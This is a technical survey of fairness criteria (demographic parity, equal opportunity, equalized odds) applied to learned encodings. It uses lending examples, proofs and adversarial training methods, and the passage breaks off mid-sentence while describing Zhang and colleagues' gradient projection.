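# Equal Opportunity and Demographic Parity as Constraints on Learned Representations

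## Encoders, groups and the two fairness criteria

In machine learning, an encoder is a function that turns raw data about a person into a shorter list of numbers, called the encoding. Other programs then work from the encoding alone. For example, a bank's encoder could turn an applicant's income, job history, address and two years of card payments into fifty numbers. Language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-4 do the same for text, and developers build classifiers on the resulting encodings (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*).

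By convention, X stands for the raw data, Z for the encoding and Y for the true outcome to be predicted, such as whether a borrower repays. Y = 1 is the favourable outcome. A classifier takes Z and returns a prediction Ŷ, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse". The letter A marks a person's group, such as their sex or race, and in the simplest case is either 0 or 1.

Deleting A from the raw data does not keep it out of the encoding, because other features together often reveal the group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) attribute this problem to "redundant encodings". Getting classifiers to treat groups comparably therefore requires a more deliberate intervention, and the encoder is one place to make it.

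### Data owners and prediction vendors

The organisation that builds an encoder often differs from those that build classifiers on it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) took its example from a 2010 Wall Street Journal article. A tracking network collected website visitors' browsing history, location and shopping habits, and sorted each visitor into one of 66 categories. One of these, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The bank Capital One used the category to decide which credit card to show a visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers towards worse credit.

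Dwork and colleagues called the network the data owner and the bank the vendor, and they trusted only the owner. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) keeps these roles, renaming the vendor the prediction vendor, and recasts the owner's problem as how to encode the data. (The paper codes the favourable outcome as Y = 0, which matters only when comparing formulas.) An owner who wanted only to provide useful data would share as much of it as possible, but one who also wants fair predictions has to decide what to leave out, often without knowing what the vendor will predict.

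Madras and colleagues distinguish an indifferent vendor, who maximises accuracy without considering fairness, from an adversarial vendor, who sets out to discriminate. An adversarial vendor with the same encoding and equally capable tools could deliberately produce any difference between groups that an indifferent vendor produces by accident, so an owner who has guarded against deliberate discrimination has also guarded against the accidental kind. Working on the encoding is attractive because the owner does the job once, and downstream users, meaning anyone who trains a classifier on the finished encoding, need neither expertise in fairness nor good will. Luo and colleagues accordingly place the responsibility for fairness with whoever produces the encoding, a responsibility that extends to classifiers not yet written.

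### The first learned fair encodings

Dwork and colleagues had already proposed an intermediate mapping from people to categories, but it needed an existing measure of how similar any two people are for the task, and it offered no procedure for people outside the original data. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) dealt with both problems by learning the mapping. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, credit them with introducing this approach. Zemel, Wu and colleagues imagined an impartial party who builds the encoding and vendors who may classify people using only that encoding.

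Their encoder uses a small set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the raw data. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, higher for nearer ones, and those probabilities make up the encoding. Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between the groups in their average probability for each prototype, the error in reconstructing X, and the error in predicting Y. The classifier scores a person by a weighted average over the prototypes, so when the group difference is zero, the average score is the same in both groups.

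Zemel and colleagues tested this on the Adult data set of 45,222 people, with sex as the group and income above $50,000 as the outcome. No prototype's probability differed between the sexes by more than 0.0027. They then reused an encoding built for income to predict age, which they had removed from the inputs. Compared with a predictor working from the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the difference between the sexes in positive predictions fell by more than 97%.

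They imposed demographic parity, under which both groups get favourable predictions at the same rate. In their closing discussion, they concede that this rule is a problem when the outcome really does differ between groups. For example, people from one population may be much more likely to succeed at university than people from another. Their method could handle this by setting quotas, but they wanted a rule that would force neither equality nor quotas, and they left finding one as an open problem. Hardt and colleagues published one answer three years later.

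### Error rates, base rates and three definitions

A lending example makes the definitions easier to follow. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that screens mortgage applications and tests its classifier on 8,000 past applicants. Of the 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repaid on time, and of the 2,000 young workers, 200 did. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1, which here means repaying on time. The base rate is one third for experienced workers and one tenth for young workers.

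Suppose the classifier accepts 1,400 of the 2,000 experienced workers who repaid and 140 of the 200 young ones. The true positive rate, which is the acceptance rate among people with Y = 1, is then 70% in both groups. Suppose it also accepts 1,200 of the 4,000 experienced workers who did not repay and 540 of the 1,800 young ones. The false positive rate, which is the acceptance rate among people with Y = 0, is 30% in both. The error rates match exactly, and yet the bank accepts 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. Base rates account for the whole difference, because in any group

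acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, compares acceptance rates and leaves the outcome out altogether:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison only among people with the favourable outcome. It amounts to equal true positive rates:

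P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Real classifiers seldom satisfy any of these exactly, so researchers report a gap, the absolute difference between the two sides. The mortgage classifier has an equal opportunity gap of 0 and a demographic parity gap of about 0.09.

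Could the bank close that last gap and keep its error rates equal? Bargh and colleagues put the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) into the acceptance formula for both groups, with base rates p₀ and p₁, and set the two results equal. What remains is

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.

Either the base rates are equal, or the classifier accepts people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. Equal opportunity on its own is less strict. The bank can keep the true positive rate at 70% in both groups and still accept 30% of each group by accepting 400 experienced workers and 460 young workers who did not repay, which gives false positive rates of 10% and about 26%.

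### The case for conditioning on the outcome

The worked examples below all use a simpler population of two equal-sized groups, in which 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would repay a loan. With 1,000 people in each group, 600 people in group 0 and 300 in group 1 would repay.

A perfect predictor accepts exactly those 600 and 300. Its acceptance rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so its demographic parity gap is 0.30. Its true positive rate is 1 in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap is 0. Hardt and colleagues' main argument is that a predictor that is right about everybody can hardly count as discriminatory, yet demographic parity forbids it whenever base rates differ. A lender can close the 0.30 gap only by refusing people who would repay, accepting people who would not, or both. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit the perfect predictor.

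Another complaint about demographic parity, which goes back to Dwork and colleagues, is that a lender can meet it and still treat people badly. Suppose the lender carefully picks 300 people from group 0, all of whom would repay, and picks 300 from group 1 at random, of whom about 90 would. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 30%, but a creditworthy person has a 50% chance of a loan in group 0 and a 30% chance in group 1, which is an equal opportunity gap of 0.20. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little training data on group 1.

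A firm can also deliberately pick unqualified members of a group to build up a bad record that will justify turning the group away later. Dwork and colleagues call this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". They mention a milder version in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the best ones. According to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), people can game several fairness criteria in this way, but demographic parity is particularly easy to game.

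A lender can also satisfy equal opportunity while choosing carelessly in one group. If it draws 500 people at random from group 1 instead of 300, it lends to about 150 of the 300 who would repay. The true positive rate is then 50% in both groups, so creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, as the criterion requires. But the lender has also made about 350 loans in group 1 that will go bad, compared with none in group 0.

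| Lender's rule | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 repayers from group 0, 300 people at random from group 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 300 repayers from group 0, 500 people at random from group 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

The lender in the bottom row would violate equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues accept that equal opportunity makes loans easier to get for would-be defaulters in groups that the lender predicts badly. They defend this because it gives the lender an incentive to improve, since the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and is the one able to collect better data. This defence works well when a bad loan hurts mainly the lender, but it is weaker when the default also hurts the borrower.

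Demographic parity can be checked without knowing Y, which is a large practical advantage. Bargh and colleagues give this as a reason for its wide use, and they show that a test in the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights amounts to demographic parity. Equal opportunity depends on recorded outcomes, which are often incomplete. For example, Chouldechova and Roth observe that a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Anyone building an encoding to satisfy equal opportunity must already have outcomes for a sample of people, as *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) explains.

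All three criteria also depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ. Hardt and colleagues construct two scenarios in which this distribution is the same. In one, the most accurate score uses a proxy for race that has no bearing of its own on repayment, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to vary with race. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but no test based only on the joint distribution can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a gap is a reason to investigate and should not count as proof of unfairness, and that the absence of a gap does not prove fairness.

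### A remedy that needs the group

Hardt and colleagues proposed meeting their criteria by adjusting a trained model's predictions, which requires no encoder and no change to training. For equal opportunity, a lender using a score such as a credit rating sets a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates are equal. Among the pairs of thresholds that achieve this, the lender chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. Equalized odds is harder to meet because the false positive rates must also be equal, and the lender may have to randomly decide some cases whose scores fall between two thresholds.

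"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. A person counted as a defaulter after falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender made money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the profit available with no constraint, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. With the single threshold, black applicants who would not default found it significantly harder to qualify than others did. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. The exact percentages depend on this one lender's break-even point, but in this case demographic parity gave up more than four times as much profit as equal opportunity.

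However, the lender has to know each applicant's group when making a decision, which is a serious obstacle in American consumer credit. Regulation B, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), barred creditors from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law provided otherwise. Guidance from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes a similar limit on asking for this information, with exceptions for purposes such as monitoring compliance. Data owners face a simpler obstacle because they cannot install thresholds in a vendor's classifier.

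An encoder can get around both. It needs the group during training, but it can make decisions from X alone. Some designs also take A as an input, and so lose this advantage. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, for example, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose model for data in tables. They describe a bank that wants to predict clients' incomes without disadvantage by sex. The bank marks sex as the sensitive column in the labelled examples it supplies, and the model puts a fixed placeholder where the sex would go for the client whose income is being predicted. Across their tests, group gaps were 32 to 75% smaller than those of the strongest comparable model, and accuracy was 2 to 11% lower.

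Equal opportunity is in one respect harder to enforce in an encoder than in a predictor. Hardt and colleagues had to equalise true positive rates for a single predictor that they could inspect. The owner of an encoding has to equalise them for every classifier that a downstream user might train, which constrains how Z is distributed in each group among people with Y = 1.

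## What each criterion demands of an encoding

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, define a fair representation as one on which every classifier satisfies the chosen criterion. *Impossibility results for fair representations* calls the same property adversarial fairness. Testing every possible classifier is impossible, but the property can be checked by comparing distributions of Z.

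### From classifiers to distributions

A yes-or-no classifier on Z amounts to a list of the values that it accepts. Call this set S. The classifier is then the indicator function of S, which returns 1 when Z is in S and 0 otherwise. Its true positive rate in group a is the probability that a person in that group with Y = 1 has an encoding in S:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = 1).

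Among people with Y = 1, Z has the same distribution in both groups exactly when every classifier on Z has the same true positive rate in both groups.

If Z has the same distribution in both groups among people with Y = 1, the right-hand side above is the same for a = 0 and a = 1, whatever S is. Every classifier therefore has equal true positive rates.

For the other direction, assume that every classifier has equal true positive rates, and pick any set S of values. The indicator function of S is itself a classifier, so by assumption

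P(Z ∈ S | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1, Y = 1).

This holds for every S, and two distributions that give every set the same probability are the same distribution.

The argument also covers encodings that only approximately meet the requirement. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. Here each event is a set S of encodings that some classifier accepts, so the distance between the two groups' distributions of Z among people with Y = 1 is the largest equal opportunity gap that any classifier on Z can have. A classifier that makes some decisions at random cannot exceed it, because its gap is at most an average of the gaps of deterministic classifiers. Hardt and colleagues observe that any predictor computed only from a score that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies it, and the same reasoning applies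 to anything computed only from Z, including scores.

Demographic parity does not condition on Y = 1, so the acceptance rate in group a is P(Z ∈ S | A = a). The same two steps show that every classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when Z has the same overall distribution in both groups. This is marginal alignment. Conditional alignment means that Z has the same distribution in both groups among people with a given outcome. Alignment on Y = 1 alone makes every classifier satisfy equal opportunity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove that alignment on both outcomes makes every classifier satisfy equalized odds.

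An encoder that gives everybody the same value of Z satisfies all three criteria but is useless. The owner therefore always pairs alignment with a requirement that Z carry information, usually about Y.

### Why constraining one classifier is weaker

If the owner makes a single classifier satisfy equal opportunity, only the set S of encoded values which that classifier accepts must have the same probability among creditworthy people in each group. Suppose 70% of creditworthy people in each group are encoded as u, and the remaining 30% as v in group 0 and w in group 1. A classifier that accepts only u has a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups. If another user of the same encoding accepts u and v, the true positive rate is 1 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1.

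Madras and colleagues measured how much information about the group remains in an encoding when a constraint applies only to predictions. They used insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, grouped by age above or below 70. They trained one encoder with no fairness constraint, others with a constraint only on the predictions of a health-risk classifier, and another against an adversary, a model that tries to guess the group from Z during training. They then trained a new network to guess each patient's age group from the finished encodings. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time. The network was right 78.7% of the time with the unconstrained encoding and 78.4 to 78.7% with the encodings from models that constrained only predictions, so constraining predictions hid almost no information about the group. Accuracy fell to 76.1% with the encoding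 trained against the adversary. Accuracy above 74% does not by itself show that this encoder failed, because it was trained for equalized odds, which allows Z to reveal the group to the extent that the outcome does.

Covering every classifier can also remove useful information from the encoding. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that alignment is sufficient for fair decisions but not necessary. A lender with one fixed cut-off needs only the rates at that cut-off to match, whereas alignment makes the whole distribution of scores match. This removes real differences between people with the same outcome. In their example, a disease tends to be more severe in one group, and conditional alignment forces the encoder to give the same value of Z to patients of differing severity, so a given value no longer indicates the same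 severity in both groups. Likewise, if creditworthy people in group 0 can typically afford larger loans, an equal opportunity encoding must remove that difference, and a bank that sets loan sizes from Z will get some of them wrong. An owner who knows which classifier will use the data may do better to constrain that classifier alone.

### Equal true positive rates with a readable group

The lending population from earlier has base rates of 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. Suppose that an encoder gives each applicant one of three values, r, s or t, with these probabilities:

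| Applicants | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, either group | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Would not repay, group 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Would not repay, group 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Everyone in group 0 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Everyone in group 1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Each probability for a whole group is the average of the probabilities for its repayers and non-repayers, weighted by their shares of the group. For example, the probability of r in group 0 is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46.

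Applicants who would repay have the same distribution in both groups, so any classifier's true positive rate is equal across the groups. That rate is 0.7 if the lender accepts only r and 0.9 if it accepts r and s. But accepting r and s gives a false positive rate of 0.3 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender would make 120 bad loans in group 0 and 560 in group 1.

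A lender could choose this classifier without wanting to discriminate. Across both groups, 85% of people with the value r would repay, compared with 24% for s and 18% for t. A lender that wants better than even odds accepts only r, and the two groups' false positive rates then happen to match too, at 0.1. A lender that charges enough interest to profit from anyone with at least a 20% chance of repaying accepts r and s. *Impossibility results for fair representations* describes a weaker property, accuracy-driven fairness, which requires only the classifiers with the lowest error to be fair. This encoding has that property for equalized odds if both kinds of error count equally, but it can lose the property if the lender changes its interest rate, whereas equal opportunity holds at any rate.

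The total variation distance between the groups' overall distributions of Z measures how much Z reveals about the group. Here it is 0.35, because the distributions differ most on the value s, which 20% of group 0 and 55% of group 1 have. The best way to guess the group from Z is to guess group 1 on seeing s and group 0 otherwise. This is right for 80% of group 0 and 55% of group 1, an average of 67.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In general, the best average accuracy across the two groups is (1 + total variation distance) / 2. *FARE* (2022) uses this connection to certify encodings, since the accuracy of the best possible guesser limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier that uses the encoding. The limit here is 0.35, and a classifier that accepts only s reaches it.

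All of these guarantees assume that the user knows nothing about an applicant except Z. Applicants encoded as s have a 60% chance of repaying in group 0 and an 11% chance in group 1. A lender that learned each applicant's group from another source would make the fewest errors by accepting everyone encoded as r, but only group 0 applicants encoded as s. The true positive rates would then be 0.9 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1.

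A second encoding of the same people can do the same damage. *Impossibility results for fair representations* shows that two features can each be perfectly fair alone and as unfair as possible together. For example, suppose one feature records each person's coin toss as 0 or 1, and another records whether the toss matches the person's group number. Each feature alone is a random bit independent of the group, but together they determine the group exactly. An owner who releases several encodings of the same people therefore has to coordinate them.

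### Equal acceptance rates with unequal true positive rates

The converse example gives the encoder perfect information about who would repay. The owner wants demographic parity with an acceptance rate of 0.5, so Z takes two values, "accept" and "refuse", and each covers half of each group. The overall distribution of Z is the same in each group, so every classifier on Z satisfies demographic parity.

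The encoder fills the "accept" places with creditworthy people first. In group 0, 600 of the 1,000 people would repay but there are only 500 places, so 100 of them miss out and the true positive rate is 0.83. In group 1, all 300 creditworthy people get a place, for a true positive rate of 1, and the other 200 places go to people who would not repay. The equal opportunity gap is 0.17, even though the encoder had access to everyone's outcome.

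To produce this result, the encoder has to treat people with the same prospects differently depending on their group. If A is not among its inputs, it has to infer the group from X. Parikh and colleagues similarly note that in medicine, when a disease looks different in two groups, mapping both groups to one distribution can mean treating similar patients differently depending on their group.

The size of the gap depends on the acceptance rate. At a common rate of 0.6, the encoder can accept all 600 repayers in group 0, and all 300 repayers plus 300 others in group 1. Both true positive rates are then 1, so a single encoding satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The remaining gap is in the false positive rates, which are 0 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1.

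Marginal alignment also permits much larger gaps in true positive rates. Let the encoder give the value u to the 600 repayers in group 0 and to 600 of the 700 people in group 1 who would not repay. Everyone else gets v. Both groups have 600 people with u and 400 with v, so every classifier that uses only this encoding satisfies demographic parity. A lender that accepts everyone with u and rejects everyone with v has a true positive rate of 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. Only the requirement to predict repayment accurately rules out this encoding.

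### What the encoding may reveal about the group

The acceptance formula from the mortgage example also holds for any set S of encodings. With p₀ and p₁ for the base rates of the two groups,

P(Z ∈ S | A = a) = pₐ × P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = 1) + (1 − pₐ) × P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = 0).

Demographic parity makes the left-hand side the same for both groups, so Z alone gives no information about a person's group, though it can when combined with the outcome. In the example with an acceptance rate of 0.5, anyone who would have repaid but has the value "refuse" must belong to group 0.

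Under equalized odds, the two probabilities on the right no longer depend on the group. Subtracting the formula for group 1 from the formula for group 0 leaves

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) = (p₀ − p₁) × [P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1) − P(Z ∈ S | Y = 0)].

So Z reveals the group only through Y, and only when base rates differ. The bracket is at most 1 in absolute value, so the demographic parity gap of any classifier is at most the difference in base rates, as Zhao and colleagues prove. An encoding equal to the true outcome reaches that limit, which is 0.3 in the lending population. The equation also extends Bargh and colleagues' incompatibility result from classifiers to encodings. If base rates differ, Z can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if it contains no information about Y.

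Equal opportunity places no condition on people with Y = 0. An encoder could assign one value of Z to everybody who would repay, a second to non-repayers in group 0, and a third to non-repayers in group 1. Every classifier that uses only Z would then have equal true positive rates across the two groups, but anyone reading Z would know the group of every non-repayer.

| Criterion | Where the distributions of Z must match | What Z may reveal about the group | Largest possible distance between the groups overall (base rates 0.6 and 0.3) |
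|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Among all people | Nothing | 0 |
| Equalized odds | Among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0 | Only what the outcome reveals | 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity | Among people with Y = 1 | Up to the exact group of everyone with Y = 0 | 0.70 |

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same conditions using mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Demographic parity requires zero mutual information between Z and A, equalized odds requires it to be zero given Y, and equal opportunity requires it to be zero among people with Y = 1. The paper also reports results on the Adult census data for encoders trained by Madras and colleagues' method. A classifier on the encoding trained for equal opportunity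 had an equal opportunity gap of 0.022. Its equalized odds gap, which adds together the gaps for the two outcomes, was 0.154, so most of that total came from people with Y = 0, whom equal opportunity does not protect. Training for equalized odds reduced the total to 0.074.

In the same comparison, the encoding trained for demographic parity had an equal opportunity gap of 0.027, only slightly larger than the gap for the encoding trained for equal opportunity. Each gap was measured with only one classifier, and a different classifier on the same encoding could have a much larger gap.

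Parikh and colleagues tested the encodings more directly. They first removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate, to widen the difference in base rates. They then trained several models to predict the group from Z, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Their score runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

| Data set and alignment | Group guessed from Z overall | Group guessed among people with the same outcome |
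|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Adult, conditional on both outcomes | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Dutch, none | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Dutch, conditional on both outcomes | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The results on these data sets fit the theory well. Marginal alignment hid group membership overall but left it easy to guess among people with the same outcome. Conditional alignment hid it much better within these outcome groups. On the Dutch data, marginal alignment reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. The pattern did not appear in two chest X-ray tasks, where every score after alignment fell between 0.59 and 0.65. No encoding was exactly aligned, so a determined user could still extract some information about the group from any of them.

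### What a discriminating user can still do

The criterion determines whom a hostile user can single out. With exact marginal alignment, the user cannot accept one group more often than the other, but may still be able to favour one group's creditworthy members over the other's. With alignment on both outcomes, the user cannot tell the groups apart among people with the same outcome. Acceptance rates can still differ, because a user who favours likely repayers will accept a larger share of the group that has a higher proportion of them.

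An equal opportunity encoding protects creditworthy people from unequal treatment by group, but it may not protect anyone else. Suppose a predatory lender makes money from fees and repossessions, and it receives the encoding that reveals the group of everyone who will default. It could lend only to the defaulters in group 1. Creditworthy people would get no loans in either group, so both true positive rates would be 0 and equal opportunity would hold. The owner can prevent such targeting by also aligning Z across groups among people with Y = 0, which turns the criterion into equalized odds.

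### The outcome in training and in use

The owner needs a sample with known outcomes to align Z among people with Y = 1, but the finished encoder has to run without outcomes because a new applicant's outcome is not yet known. In Madras and colleagues' design for equal opportunity and equalized odds, for example, the adversary receives Y during training but the encoder does not, and the researchers keep only the encoder after training.

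Because the encoder never sees Y, it cannot apply a special rule to people who will repay. It has to process all applicants so that the distributions match among those who do repay. The alignment uses only people known to have Y = 1, and examples with Y = 0 help only to make Z a good predictor.

Demographic parity requires no outcome data, even in training. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) describes a data producer who learns the encoding from X and the group, without access to the outcome that a user will later predict. The guarantee of equal acceptance rates holds for any prediction task on the same population. An equal opportunity guarantee covers only the outcome used in training, so if the producer aligned Z among people who repay their loans, the guarantee does not extend to an employer who uses the same encoding to predict job performance.

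## Training against an adversary that knows the outcome

An owner who knows the groups and outcomes of a sample of people can check an encoding by training a classifier to predict each person's group from Z. If the predictions are good, the groups' distributions of Z differ and the encoder needs to change. Adversarial training makes this check part of training the encoder. It alternates between training the classifier, called the adversary, to predict the group and changing the encoder to make those predictions worse. The fairness criterion depends on whose encodings the adversary receives and whether it also receives their outcomes.

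### The training loop

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, took this method from domain adaptation, where a similar adversary helps to make data from two sources indistinguishable. Their system has four neural networks. The encoder turns X into Z, a decoder reconstructs X from Z, a classifier predicts Y from Z, and the adversary estimates the probability that a person belongs to group 1. A single loss combines their results:

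L = α × (reconstruction error) + β × (adversary's success) + γ × (prediction error).

The adversary's success is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to each person's true group. This is 0 if it always assigns a probability of 100%, and −0.69 if it always assigns 50%. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and classifier to make L smaller, and the adversary to make L larger. An owner with only one prediction task in mind can set α to 0. β is the weight on fairness. At β = 0 the adversary has no influence, and at a very high β the best encoder gives everybody the same Z.

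Edwards and Storkey train on small random batches of data, updating only the adversary on one batch and only the other networks on the next. The adversary and the encoder have to stay roughly matched, because an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak signal about how to improve, and one that is too poor gives it an uninformative signal. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. They offer no guarantee that training converges.

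*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had introduced a way to update all the networks in one step. Ordinary training works backwards from a loss, calculating how much a small change in each weight of the network would alter that loss (the gradient), and then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers it. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it passes Z on unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) writes the layer, with λ = 1, as a "pseudo-function" R with two incompatible properties:

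R(z) = z and dR/dz = −I,

where I is the identity matrix. No real function has both, but software can easily apply one rule forwards and the other backwards. The adversary then learns to guess the group in the usual way, while the same calculation pushes the encoder in the opposite direction.

The number λ has the same role as β. Suppose raising one of the encoder's weights would lower the prediction loss at a rate of 2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 3, because Z would carry more information about both repayment and group. Without an adversary, training raises the weight. With gradient reversal, the net benefit of raising it is 2 − 3λ, so training still raises it if λ is below 2/3 and lowers it if λ is above 2/3.

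Edwards and Storkey compared their method with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes on the Adult data and on about 100,000 American hospital records, with race as the group. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five data splits. The adversarial encodings gave a better balance of accuracy and demographic parity across most of the range on both data sets. Raising β relative to γ steadily reduced the demographic parity gap on Adult, until further increases made little difference.

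The adversary is trained on people with both outcomes, in the proportions in which they occur, but is not given each person's outcome as an input. Defeating it therefore makes the overall distribution of Z the same in both groups, which is marginal alignment. Equal opportunity requires a different adversary.

### Showing the adversary only people with Y = 1

The simplest change is to train the adversary only on people with Y = 1 while still training the classifier on everyone, as Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) do in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. The encoder then incurs no penalty for revealing the group of anyone with Y = 0. Their example is a filter for dangerous online content, where the "group" is a post's topic and Y = 1 means that the post is harmless. The encoder can keep features that indicate danger in only one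 topic, such as a particular slur, but it has to hide the topic of harmless posts.

They tested this on the Adult data, with sex as the group. With no adversary, accuracy was 0.823 and the demographic parity gap was 0.191. The gap between the sexes was 0.059 among high earners (over $50,000), which is the equal opportunity gap, and 0.108 among low earners (everyone else). They then added adversaries trained on different samples, usually of 2,000 people, and averaged ten runs for each setting. As the theory predicts, the gap within each income group shrank most when the adversary was trained on that group.

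Only 15% of the high earners are women, so an adversary trained on a random sample of high earners can be right 85% of the time by always predicting "man", and it gains little from using Z. When Beutel and colleagues trained the adversary on equal numbers of men and women, all the gaps shrank much more and results varied less between runs, but accuracy also fell further.

The sample could also be small, since 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, were enough for a significant effect in most cases. This helps an owner who has to pay for information about people's groups, or ask for it. However, Beutel and colleagues measured the gaps of the classifier they trained together with the encoder. An adversary trained on only 500 people could easily miss a difference that a downstream user with more data would find.

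### What a fully balanced sample enforces

Beutel and colleagues also tried a sample balanced by both sex and income, and all three gaps fell. They associate a sample containing both outcomes with demographic parity. That is correct if the outcomes occur in their natural proportions within each group, but balancing the sample changes those proportions and therefore the criterion.

Suppose the sample has equal numbers of all four combinations of group and outcome. Half of each group then has Y = 1, whatever the real base rates are, and the encodings that the adversary sees from group a follow the average

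Qₐ = ½ × P(Z | A = a, Y = 1) + ½ × P(Z | A = a, Y = 0).

Even the best possible adversary does no better than chance exactly when Q₀ = Q₁. For any classifier on Z, this means that

TPR₀ + FPR₀ = TPR₁ + FPR₁,

where the subscripts are the groups. Unlike under equalized odds, only the sum of the two rates has to match, so a higher true positive rate in one group can make up for a lower false positive rate. Demographic parity would weight the two rates by the real base rates, which differ between the groups. The condition Q₀ = Q₁ amounts to demographic parity in an artificial population where half of each group would repay.

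The lending population, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, shows how far this can be from either criterion. Let Z take two values, "accept" and "refuse", with these rates of acceptance:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Average of the two | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Group 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The adversary receives "accept" for half of each group, so it cannot predict group membership better than chance. Yet a lender that follows Z has gaps of 0.2 in both equal opportunity and false positive rates, and a demographic parity gap of 0.16. An encoding that equals the outcome in group 0 and its opposite in group 1 would also leave this adversary at chance, with an equal opportunity gap of 1. The prediction loss penalizes such encodings, which may explain why all three gaps fell on the Adult data, but the adversary's objective does not guarantee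 that they will fall.

For equal opportunity, the adversary's training sample should include only people with Y = 1, balanced across groups. For equalized odds, the adversary needs each person's outcome as an input, so that opposite differences between groups at Y = 0 and Y = 1 cannot cancel out.

### An adversary that sees only predictions

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train an adversary to guess the group from the model's prediction, a score between 0 and 1, rather than from the encoding. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only this score. For equalized odds, it also receives the outcome Y. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people with Y = 1, as in Beutel and colleagues' method.

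They also changed how the model learns. A step that improves predictions can incidentally make the group easier to guess. Before each update, Zhang and colleagues remove the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, and then add a push against the adversary:

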